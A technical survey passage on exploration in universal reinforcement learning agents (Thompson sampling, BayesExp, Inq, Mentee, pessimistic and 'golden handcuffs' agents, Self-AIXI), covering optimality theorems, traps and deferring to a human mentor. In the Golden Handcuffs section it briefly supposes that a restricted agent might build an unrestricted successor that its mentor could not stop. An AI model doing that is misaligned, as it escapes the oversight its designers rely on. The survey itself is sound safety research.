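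Let $n = 1000$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever, since searching could gain at most 0.001 per step. Thompson sampling never pulls arm 1, because arm 1 is not the best arm in any environment. It tries the other arms in random order until one gives a reward. Over the first 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret is $\varepsilon n = 1$, while Thompson sampling's is about $n/2 = 500$. The Bayes-optimal agent's expected discounted reward is 0.999, and Thompson sampling's is about 0.10.

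The figure of $n/2$ is for an agent that makes a new draw after every pull. An agent that keeps each draw for a full effective horizon does even worse, because it pulls each wrong arm hundreds of times before it draws again.

The ranking eventually reverses. Thompson sampling finds the hidden arm and then loses nothing more, while the Bayes-optimal agent loses another 0.001 at every step. If Thompson sampling draws a new environment after every pull, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret exceeds Thompson sampling's after about 500,000 steps and stays higher.

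Bayes-optimality weights every reward by its discount and every environment by its probability, so it favours an agent that accepts a reward of 0.999. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to eventually find the last 0.001, however much reward it loses in the process. Leike and colleagues note that no finite number of steps affects whether an agent is asymptotically optimal, so such an agent "can be arbitrarily lazy".

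An agent can still come close to meeting both criteria. In AIXI's class, the mixture $\xi$ is itself one of the environments, so the designer can give it a prior weight of 0.99 and choose the rest of the prior so that this weight never changes. Thompson sampling then follows the Bayes-optimal policy after 99% of its draws, and the designer can bring the agent's value in the mixture as close to the maximum as desired by setting the weight closer to 1. The agent remains optimal in mean because the other draws provide the exploration that AIXI lacks.

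### Actions that only provide information

Thompson sampling also has a weakness that more time doesn't remove. It takes only actions that are optimal in some environment it considers possible, so it never takes actions whose only benefit is information. Suppose the slot machines come with a button that pays 0 but shows which arm pays 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05. The Bayes-optimal agent presses the button once and then earns 1 forever, which is worth 0.99, compared with 0.95 for arm 1. Its total regret is 1. Thompson sampling never presses the button, because in each environment pulling the paying arm immediately is better, and its total regret is still about 500.

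*The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2017) describes a similar problem in linear bandits, which are like slot machines where pulling one arm also gives information about others. The paper proves that no algorithm based on Thompson sampling or optimism achieves the lowest possible rate of regret, and that such algorithms can be arbitrarily far from it even in very simple cases. The most efficient way to learn may be to pull an arm the agent already knows is inferior. Thompson sampling rarely does this, because it becomes less likely to choose an arm as the evidence against that arm grows.

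## BayesExp and Inq: exploring to gain information

Thompson sampling never takes an action that gives no reward but shows which other action is best. A Bayesian agent can avoid this weakness by calculating how much it expects to learn from an action. The agents BayesExp and Inq follow the Bayes-optimal policy most of the time and explore when they expect to learn enough.

### Measuring what an action teaches

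An agent has learned something if its weights have changed. Suppose it has history $h$ and then sees $h'$. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\text{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh')\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

The agent doesn't know $h'$ in advance, but it can average the gain over all possible futures, weighting each by its probability under its mixture. We write $V_{\text{IG}}^{\pi,m}(h)$ for the average gain from following policy $\pi$ for $m$ steps.

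In the button example, 1,000 environments are equally likely and the button identifies the true one, so pressing it gives $\log_2 1000$, or about 9.97, bits of information. Pulling arm 1 gives none, and pulling an untested arm gives only 0.011 bits on average, because it will probably rule out just one environment.

A noisier case is the agent that abandoned the risky slot machine when it gave the machine a 1/17 probability of being good. Another success would raise that probability to 1/5, a gain of 0.166 bits of information, and another failure would lower it to 1/65, a gain of 0.034 bits. Since the agent gives success a probability of 4/17, it expects to gain 0.065 bits from one more pull.

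Leike instead defines the gain as the fall in entropy, a measure of the agent's uncertainty, of the weights. The two definitions have the same average but can differ for a single percept. A success here would raise the entropy from 0.32 to 0.72 bits, because the agent would become less sure that the machine is bad.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) studies an agent whose only goal is to gain information, and shows that it doesn't mistake noise for information. Orseau's earlier agents from 2011 looked for improbable percepts, so they could keep watching tosses of a fair coin forever, because each toss is unpredictable. If the 2013 agent already knows that the coin is fair, the result of a toss doesn't change its weights, so it gains no information.

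### Why there is only so much to learn

The expected gain can also be written as

$$V_{\text{IG}}^{\pi,m}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\text{KL}_m(\nu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi)$$

where $\text{KL}_m$ is the divergence between the predictions of $\nu$ and those of the mixture for the next $m$ steps. A policy therefore teaches the agent something only if the remaining environments disagree about its results.

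The weights start with entropy $\text{Ent}(w) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2(1/w(\nu))$. Averaged over the mixture, all future gains together cannot exceed this amount, because each gain uses up some of the initial uncertainty. The mixture gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times its probability in the true environment $\mu$. In $\mu$, the gains that the agent expects along the way therefore add up, on average, to at most

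$$\frac{\text{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}$$

For the risky slot machine, the initial entropy is 1 bit and the true environment has weight 1/2, so the bound is 2 bits.

Besides giving the true environment positive weight, the prior must have finite entropy, but the entropy can be infinite when the class is infinite. Cohen and colleagues ensure that it is finite by making the simplicity prior slightly steeper, with weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$.

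This limit explains how Orseau and colleagues' agent can learn the consequences of actions it does not take. Its expected information gain must fall to zero, and because it always follows the policy with the highest expected gain, the expected gain from every other policy must fall to zero too.

### BayesExp

Leike points out that an agent can't simply gain information until it knows enough and then switch to collecting reward. The right moment to switch depends on how close the agent's value is to the optimal value in the true environment, which the agent doesn't know.

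BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, switches back and forth according to expected information gain, which the agent can calculate from its own beliefs. It uses a list of thresholds $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \ldots$ that shrink towards zero. At step $t$ it checks whether the most informative policy for the next effective horizon would bring more than the threshold:

$$\max_\pi V_{\text{IG}}^{\pi,m}(h_{<t}) > \varepsilon_t, \qquad m = H_t(\varepsilon_t)$$

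If so, it follows that policy for all $m$ steps and ignores reward. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and checks again.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.1, for example, the horizon is 22 steps. An agent that has abandoned the risky machine expects 22 more pulls to remove nearly all of its remaining 0.32 bits of uncertainty. This expected gain in information exceeds the threshold, so BayesExp pulls the machine 22 times. If the machine is good, the agent will almost certainly discover this and stay with it.

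Leike gives the theorem that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments, including random ones, if the effective horizon never shrinks and

$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{\varepsilon_t\,t} \to 0$$

Each exploration phase started by step $t$ has an expected information gain of more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits. Because the total information is limited, the average number of phases is at most a constant divided by $\varepsilon_t$. Each phase lasts at most $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, so this condition ensures that the fraction of time the agent spends exploring goes to zero. Between phases, the agent expects little new information from any policy. Its predictions for every policy are therefore nearly correct over the horizon, and its Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal in the true environment.

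With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$, the ratio is about 1% at step 1,000,000. Suitable thresholds exist whenever the horizon grows more slowly than time. With discount weights $1/(t(t+1))$, no thresholds work, because a single phase is longer than the agent's whole past once $\varepsilon_t$ is below 1/2.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) also gives guarantees for finite times. It shows that carefully combining the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one leads to minimax bounds on sample complexity, the number of steps at which the agent is seriously suboptimal. Minimax here means that no algorithm can guarantee a much smaller number in the worst case.

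BayesExp has two drawbacks. It values information that has no effect on reward, so it would leave a slot machine that always gives the maximum reward to explore anything else on which its environments differ. It is also deterministic, so it cannot be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

### Inq

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, makes exploration random. Cohen and colleagues call an exploratory plan an expedition. For each length $m$, Inq works out the $m$-step expedition with the highest expected information gain. It also keeps track of the expeditions it could have started earlier, because otherwise it could never complete a long one. Let $V$ be the expected gain of the best $m$-step expedition that started $k$ steps ago, calculated at its start. Inq takes the next action of this expedition with probability

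$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta V\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. If it selects no expedition, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The cap is 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for each two-step expedition and 1/36 for each three-step expedition. An expedition of length $m$ has at most $m$ possible starting points, so all expeditions of that length together have probability at most $1/(m(m+1))$. These limits add up to 1 over all lengths.

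With $\eta = 1$, the one-step expedition makes Inq press the button at the first step with probability 1/2. For the abandoned slot machine, the one-step expedition has probability 0.065, and longer expeditions increase the chance that Inq pulls it again.

Inq never commits to an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to select that expedition at three steps in a row, which at the cap happens with probability $(1/36)^3$, or 1 in 46,656. Inq thus avoids the repeated drops in value that the burst-exploring agent has, though its way of exploring looks inefficient.

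### Why Inq becomes strongly optimal

The proof first shows that exploration fades. If an $m$-step expedition has probability $\rho$ at each of its steps, Inq completes it with probability at least $\rho^m$. By the rule above, its expected gain is at least $\rho/\eta$. The next $m$ steps therefore bring an expected gain of at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$. Since the total gain is limited,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t \rho_t^{\,m+1}\Big] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\text{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}$$

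where $\rho_t$ is the probability of the expedition that starts at step $t$. The factor $m$ is there because expeditions that start at neighbouring steps overlap, and the proof splits them into $m$ groups without overlaps. A finite sum means that $\rho_t$ goes to zero with probability 1.

This holds for each length separately, but there are infinitely many lengths. The caps ensure that all expeditions of $n$ or more steps together have a probability of at most $1/n$, which is negligible for large enough $n$. Only finitely many shorter lengths then remain, so the total probability of exploring also goes to zero.

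The next step is to show that Inq has learned enough by then. If $\rho_t$ goes to zero, so does the expected gain of the best $m$-step expedition, and therefore that of every other $m$-step plan. The gain of a plan $\alpha$ is at least

$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\,\text{KL}_m(\mu^{\alpha} \,\|\, \xi^{\alpha})$$

and with probability 1 the weight of the true environment stays above some positive number. The divergence must therefore go to zero. Inq's predictions become accurate for everything it could do over the next $m$ steps, including what it never does.

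A bounded horizon turns accurate predictions into good actions. Under geometric discounting, for instance, some fixed number of steps always contains nearly all the remaining discount weight. Let $\pi_\xi^*$ be the Bayes-optimal policy and $\pi^\dagger$ Inq's policy. Then, up to errors that vanish with time,

$$V_\mu^* \approx V_\xi^{\pi_\mu^*} \;\le\; V_\xi^{\pi_\xi^*} \approx V_\mu^{\pi_\xi^*} \approx V_\mu^{\pi^\dagger}$$

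The first two approximations hold because the predictions are accurate, and the last holds because exploration fades. The inequality holds because no policy has a higher value in the mixture than the Bayes-optimal policy. Inq's value therefore converges to the optimal value with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones.

The argument fails when the horizon grows. Predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps, but the number of steps that matter may grow faster than the number the agent can predict accurately.

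Like the randomised agent in the two-action environments, Inq is not covered by the impossibility proof for deterministic agents, because its probability of exploring can go to zero while it still explores infinitely often. Inq also explores with higher probability when there is more to learn. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* notes that random exploration with probability $1/t$ can fail when something is visible only at increasingly rare steps. Inq becomes more likely to explore at those steps.

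The proof gives no useful information about speed. In the environment described earlier, 29 consecutive downs unlock a reward of 1. Suppose Inq considers only this environment and the plain one, has been playing up for a long time, and gives the environment with the lock so little weight that up remains its Bayes-optimal action throughout. An expedition too short to open the lock has no expected information gain, so Inq gives it zero probability. Inq therefore plays the first down with probability at most 1/29, the second with probability at most 1/28, and so on. The chance that a run of downs starting at a given step opens the lock is at most 1/29!, or about 1 in $9 \times 10^{30}$.

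### Optimism as another source of exploration

Optimistic agents assume they are in the most rewarding environment still possible, and they explore without measuring information. Sunehag and Hutter proved that such agents are asymptotically optimal in finite classes of environments and in compact ones, where a finite number of environments can approximate all the others to any desired accuracy. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, they proved limits on the number of errors only for deterministic environments, and their results for random ones are only asymptotic.

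The class of all computable environments is too large for this simple form of optimism. Suppose that up always gives reward 1/2 and down always gives reward 0. For every step $T$, the class also contains an environment in which down gives reward 1 from step $T$ onwards. An optimist that considers all of these environments plays down at step 1 and gets reward 0. This rules out $T = 1$ but not $T = 2$, so the optimist plays down again, and so on forever. An agent that weighs environments by a prior can't be misled forever in this way, because the environments with later and later $T$ eventually have very little total weight.

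### Experiments in grid-worlds

No computer can run these agents on all computable environments, but researchers have tested approximations on small classes of environments. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran the first experiments on variants of AIXI, using the *AIXIjs* software. They stress that these agents are models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms.

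Aslanides and colleagues ran their main test in a maze of 10 × 10 tiles with one hidden dispenser. At each step on the dispenser, the agent received a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. It received −1 for walking over an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. The agent saw only which neighbouring tiles were walls. In the simpler model class, it knew the maze and considered 100 possible locations for the dispenser. In the richer one, it was uncertain about every tile. The discount factor was 0.99, and the planner sampled 600 futures, each six steps long. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

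AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps with either model. In a larger maze with several dispensers, it settled for an inferior one and never found the best. In one run with the richer model, the information-seeking agent found the dispenser early but ignored it, and it had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. Agents that looked for improbable percepts explored less because the dispenser's random payouts kept attracting them.

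Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI, although it is asymptotically optimal in mean and AIXI is not. It sampled a possible location for the reward, went there and waited, which is a slow way to search a maze. If the location was more than six steps away, the reward was beyond the planning horizon and the agent did nothing useful. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a ten-step horizon, because planning in one environment takes less computation than planning in a mixture.

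Aslanides and colleagues described BayesExp but reported no runs of it. Cohen and colleagues compared it with Inq and Thompson sampling in 2019, again with one dispenser, a payout probability of 0.75, 50 runs, 600 samples and a six-step planner. They set $\eta$ to 1. The three agents performed about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but on a 20 × 20 grid Inq and BayesExp were about equal and both beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think Thompson sampling did worse because it more often drew a dispenser position beyond the planner's reach, and then acted at random. Inq and BayesExp always had an incentive to visit new tiles, which is all that good exploration requires in a grid.

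These experiments can show whether an exploration rule works as intended and how quickly it finds a reward in a particular maze. They also show practical problems that the theorems don't cover, such as Thompson sampling's trouble with a short-sighted planner. But they cannot confirm or refute a theorem about limits, because any finite run is compatible with any later behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.99, planning six steps ahead covers only about 6% of the discount weight, so the tested agents don't plan as far ahead as the proofs assume. The grids are also so easy that they can't separate strong from weak optimality. Cohen and colleagues note that even occasional random actions are enough for asymptotic optimality in Markov decision processes.

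In 2026, Kim and Lee compared approximations of AIXI and of their own agent, AIQI, which predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the environment. The tasks were a 4 × 4 grid, a simplified poker game, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. They ran each task with eight random seeds, for 100,000 steps with AIQI and 10,000 with the AIXI approximation, which needs much more time per step. For the same running time, AIQI collected more reward on all three tasks, but Kim and Lee note that the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. AIQI explored by acting at random, almost always at first and much less often later. Kim and Lee suggest studying it with more sophisticated exploration, such as that of knowledge-seeking agents.

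## Traps, and the Mentee agent that learns from a mentor

In the grid-world experiments so far, an agent could recover from any mistake. It cannot recover from falling into a trap, but asymptotic optimality does not depend on past losses, so a trapped agent still counts as optimal.

Suppose an agent enters a trap at step 1 and gets reward 0 forever. It acts optimally from step 2 on, because no action can get it more, so it can still be asymptotically optimal. Now suppose another agent gets reward 0.9 at every step and never opens a door that, in some environments, leads to reward 1 forever. In those environments it falls short by 0.1 at every step, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Requiring asymptotic optimality therefore also pushes agents into traps, since any untried door might lead to the higher reward.

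### Destroyed or incapacitated

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, turns this into a theorem. They deliberately leave the meaning of "destroyed" open. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, or that a particular person who read the history would call the agent destroyed. The theorem covers any event whose occurrence can be determined from a history.

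An agent is "incapacitated" when its destruction has become inaccessible. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring and a computable policy, followed for $k$ steps from any such situation, causes the event with probability above some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction has lost much of its ability to act, though they grant that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program.

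The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment $\mu$, which they call No Heaven. The agent's value must not approach the maximum:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible with probability 1. If that event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

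To see why, suppose the environment $\mu$ has a lever that destroys the agent with probability 1% at each pull, and the agent has survived $n$ pulls. Another computable environment is identical to $\mu$ until the next pull, after which it gives reward 1 forever. If the agent never pulls the lever again, it can't tell the two apart. In the second environment, its value then stays some margin below the maximum of 1, which it could reach with a single pull. A strongly optimal agent must therefore pull again. This holds for every $n$, so the agent keeps pulling as long as the lever is there. Its chance of surviving 459 pulls is below 1%, and the chance falls to zero as the pulls continue.

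The argument extends by induction to plans of several steps. The agent must take the first step of a plan infinitely often, because that step might lead to heaven. It must also follow the first step with the second infinitely often, because the two together might lead to heaven, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Unlike Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof, this argument covers randomised agents, including Inq.

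Cohen, Catt and Hutter state a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents. Either destruction happens, or it can no longer be reached from situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

### When the theorem has no force

The No Heaven assumption fails if the agent finds a slot machine that always gives a reward of 1. The agent then has nothing to gain from the lever and can leave it alone. The assumption allows rewards of 1 infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly the whole horizon. Designers could promise an agent near-maximal rewards forever, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that the agent could then stop exploring, in effect freezing its policy. They add that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything anyway, even when a heaven is available.

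Whether the assumption holds also depends on the reward scale. If rewards in the true environment never exceed 0.9 but the agent considers rewards of 1 possible, there is no heaven. An agent that knew the limit was 0.9 could stop exploring once it earned that much.

Some healthy agents also count as "incapacitated". Suppose that from step 2 on, an agent has a $1/t^2$ chance of being destroyed at each step $t$. It survives forever with probability 1/2. Because the risk eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, destruction counts as inaccessible, and the surviving agent counts as incapacitated even though it is unharmed.

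A reader of the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* also objected that the theorem concerns agents that must succeed in every computable universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow, whereas people know the laws won't change. The reply was that people are only pretty sure of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty agents still have to choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

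Another reader asked why the lesson wasn't simply to use Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think that, given their theorem, it seems reasonable for AIXI to give up exploring. But AIXI's balance between learning and safety depends on its prior, and nothing guarantees that the balance is right. The post therefore recommends leaving exploration to a person or some other trusted party.

### How Mentee decides when to defer

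Mentee is a Bayesian agent that follows this advice. At each step it either takes the Bayes-optimal action or lets a mentor choose. It begins with a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies, and it defers when it expects to learn enough about either. The probability of deferring is

$$p_{\text{defer}} = \sum_{m}\sum_{k<m} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\}$$

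where $V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. With $\eta = 0.1$, an expected gain of 5 bits from a single step adds 0.25 to the probability, and a gain of 10 bits or more adds 0.5. The rule closely resembles Inq's, but Inq follows the most informative plan, however dangerous, while Mentee gains only the information that the mentor's own behaviour provides.

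If the effective horizon is bounded, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\,\big[V_\mu^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Mentee thus ends up doing at least as well as the mentor would. The proof again uses the fact that Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from deferring, it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately, and it would adopt that policy if its own were worse.

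This criterion no longer pushes the agent into traps, but it still doesn't penalise the agent for falling into one. Both values start from the history that Mentee has produced, so if Mentee falls into a trap, the mentor would do equally badly from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that a wrong generalisation could still destroy Mentee while it is collecting reward.

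The strength of the guarantee also depends on how well the mentor performs. If the mentor always stands still, Mentee only has to do as well as an agent that stands still. Without a mentor, the criterion sets no standard for an agent to meet.

The mentor in the experiment was weak: it knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 per step forever, and a 20% chance of containing a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The planner again searched six steps ahead, but it sampled 1,200 futures instead of 600.

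Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps, with an uncertainty of 2.5 percentage points. Deferring sometimes reduced its reward, because the mentor led it away from a dispenser and its short-sighted planner was slow to find the way back.

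The comparison did not include AIXI. The agents initially considered each cell equally likely to be a trap, a dispenser, a wall or empty. By those beliefs, an unknown cell had a one-in-four chance of being a trap, so a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor would have good reason to stay where it is. The experiment supports safe exploration over reckless exploration, but it doesn't show how much the mentor adds to the caution a Bayes-optimal agent would already have.

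### An agent that assumes the worst

Changing how the agent plans can also make it safer between deferrals. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects environments, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

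In the earlier two-step choice between safe and risky, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.9$ considers both environments. Playing safe twice guarantees a total of 1.0, while the best plan that starts with risky guarantees only 0.5, so the agent plays safe, although AIXI would try risky.

Such an agent hardly explores, so it too needs a mentor. At each step it draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the mentor's value in that environment. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

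They also prove a safety theorem. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened and that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent. Its class contains an environment $\mu_E$ that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then pays 0 forever. This is the hell of the dogmatic prior, now put to good use. As long as $\mu_E$ is among the environments considered, any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The probability that it ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

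$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}, \qquad c_E = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}$$

This can require extreme pessimism. If the true environment has prior weight 1/1,000 and $\mu_E$ takes 20 more bits to describe under a simplicity prior, then to keep the failure probability to 1%, the agent can ignore no more than about a hundred-billionth of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period of mentor control, which would raise the weight of the true environment.

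The performance result requires only that the agent's class of mentor models contains the mentor's policy. The safety result is useful only if the mentor doesn't cause $E$ either, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. In one example, a mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads pays more, so the agent learns to prefer heads. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. The mentor alone would probably never cause $E$, but with the agent involved it happens with probability 1. A sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly doesn't take the action that causes $E$, so the mentor must usually take it, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to 99%.

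### An advisor who never enters a trap

Leike and colleagues obtained sublinear regret by assuming that the environment is recoverable, which rules out traps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, allows traps but gives the agent an advisor who can take single actions on its behalf. The advisor must be "$\varepsilon$-sane", which means that in every state it avoids all actions that reduce long-run value and takes some long-run optimal action with probability above $\varepsilon$. On slot machines, even a random advisor can be $\varepsilon$-sane, because no pull does lasting harm.

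The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling in which each hypothesis covers both the environment and the advisor. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the advisor. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, since otherwise even a very unlikely hypothesis could make it delegate.

Over a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the regret grows at most like $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, a regret bound penalises an agent for falling into a trap.

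In return, Kosoy assumes much more. The advisor must be safe everywhere, there can be only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must tune the algorithm to a particular $\gamma$. The bound is also only useful for long horizons. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and small, recoverable mistakes, it is vacuous until the horizon exceeds roughly 90 million steps, even if we set its unspecified constant to 1.

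### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent. Its agent maximises ordinary expected value, but its prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, while true rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent used to good rewards then has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With $L = 1{,}000$, a 0.2% chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor.

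A mentor also takes control at random times, and the agent may have several mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ over $T$ steps, for any $\epsilon > 0$. The earlier pessimistic agent had no such bound. But these comparisons, too, start from the agent's current position. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem's schedule also still gives the mentors control about 70% of the time around step 1,000,000 and about 4% around step $10^{12}$.

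The safety theorem is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's because it holds with certainty. If $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a fixed constant, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. A larger $L$ extends this guarantee to more complex events but weakens the performance bound. Even if $C$ is 0, an event that takes 30 bits to describe requires an $L$ of about a billion. The performance bound contains the term $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$, so with that $L$ it guarantees nothing for the first $10^{56}$ steps.

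Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, including results that require more skill than any mentor has. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Counting catastrophes

An agent can have a low average rate of mistakes and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If it runs a 1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about $e^{-100}$. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and defines regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to go to zero as the number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025)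 sets the same goal and also considers a sum in place of the product, to measure total irreversible damage.

Plaut and colleagues replace the Bayesian prior with the assumption that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Even so, they prove that in the worst case any algorithm either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter, whose safety bound depends on the prior weight of the true environment and so isn't uniform over all environments. If the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, both the regret and the rate of asking can go to zero.

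A lone agent can be cautious, but Ebtekar and Cohen note that in fully general environments it cannot guarantee its own safety. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a cautious agent on slot machines in worlds that may be safe or risky. The agent assigns probabilities to the payoffs but not to whether the world is risky, so it prepares for the worse case. When only 1% of worlds were risky, this caution gave it substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents.

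## Self-AIXI and AIQI: agents that predict their own behaviour

Mentee models its mentor's policy as well as the environment. An agent can model its own policy in the same way, which leaves it much less to compute. AIXI rates an action by finding the best response to every percept that might follow, then the best response to every percept after that, and so on. A self-predicting agent rates an action by predicting what it will do afterwards, and maximises only over the next action.

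Game-playing programs such as MuZero already do something similar by searching a few moves ahead and training a model to predict the moves the search picks. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues argue that pure planning is wasteful because the agent has to start planning again after every percept. Their agent, Self-AIXI, replaces planning with learning as far as possible.

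### One mixture for the world and one for the agent

Self-AIXI uses AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture, $\zeta$, over a countable class of policies. If $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the weight of policy $\pi$ after history $h$, then

$$\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

The agent treats its own actions as data and updates these weights by Bayes' rule. Self-AIXI then chooses

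$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a_t} Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t}, a_t)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta$ is the expected value, in the mixture $\xi$, of taking $a_t$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's rule has the same form, with the best possible later behaviour in place of the predicted behaviour.

At first $\zeta$ may predict poor play. But the agent takes the action with the highest value, which is at least the average value of the actions $\zeta$ predicts, and $\zeta$ learns from that choice. $\zeta$ then predicts slightly better play, which changes the values used for the next choice. Ideally, these small improvements add up to full planning. In experiments by Catt and colleagues, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

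The main theorem about Self-AIXI compares it with AIXI, rather than with an agent that knows the true environment. It states that the expected difference between AIXI's value $V_\xi^*$ and Self-AIXI's value $V_\xi^{\pi_S}$ goes to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. This goal was chosen because AIXI does not meet the stronger criteria of asymptotic optimality, and agents that do meet them run into traps. Even with a complete proof, the guarantee for Self-AIXI would therefore be only as good as its prior.

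### What the proof left open

Wyeth and colleagues found an error in Catt and colleagues' definition of $Q_\xi^\zeta$, which averages over policies using the weights from before the action. The action is evidence about which policy the agent is following, so the agent has to update the weights on it before taking the average.

The proof also assumes that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy, but it doesn't construct such a class. It further assumes that the policy is "sensible off-policy", a condition on what would happen after actions the agent does not take. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition technical and slightly unnatural, and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

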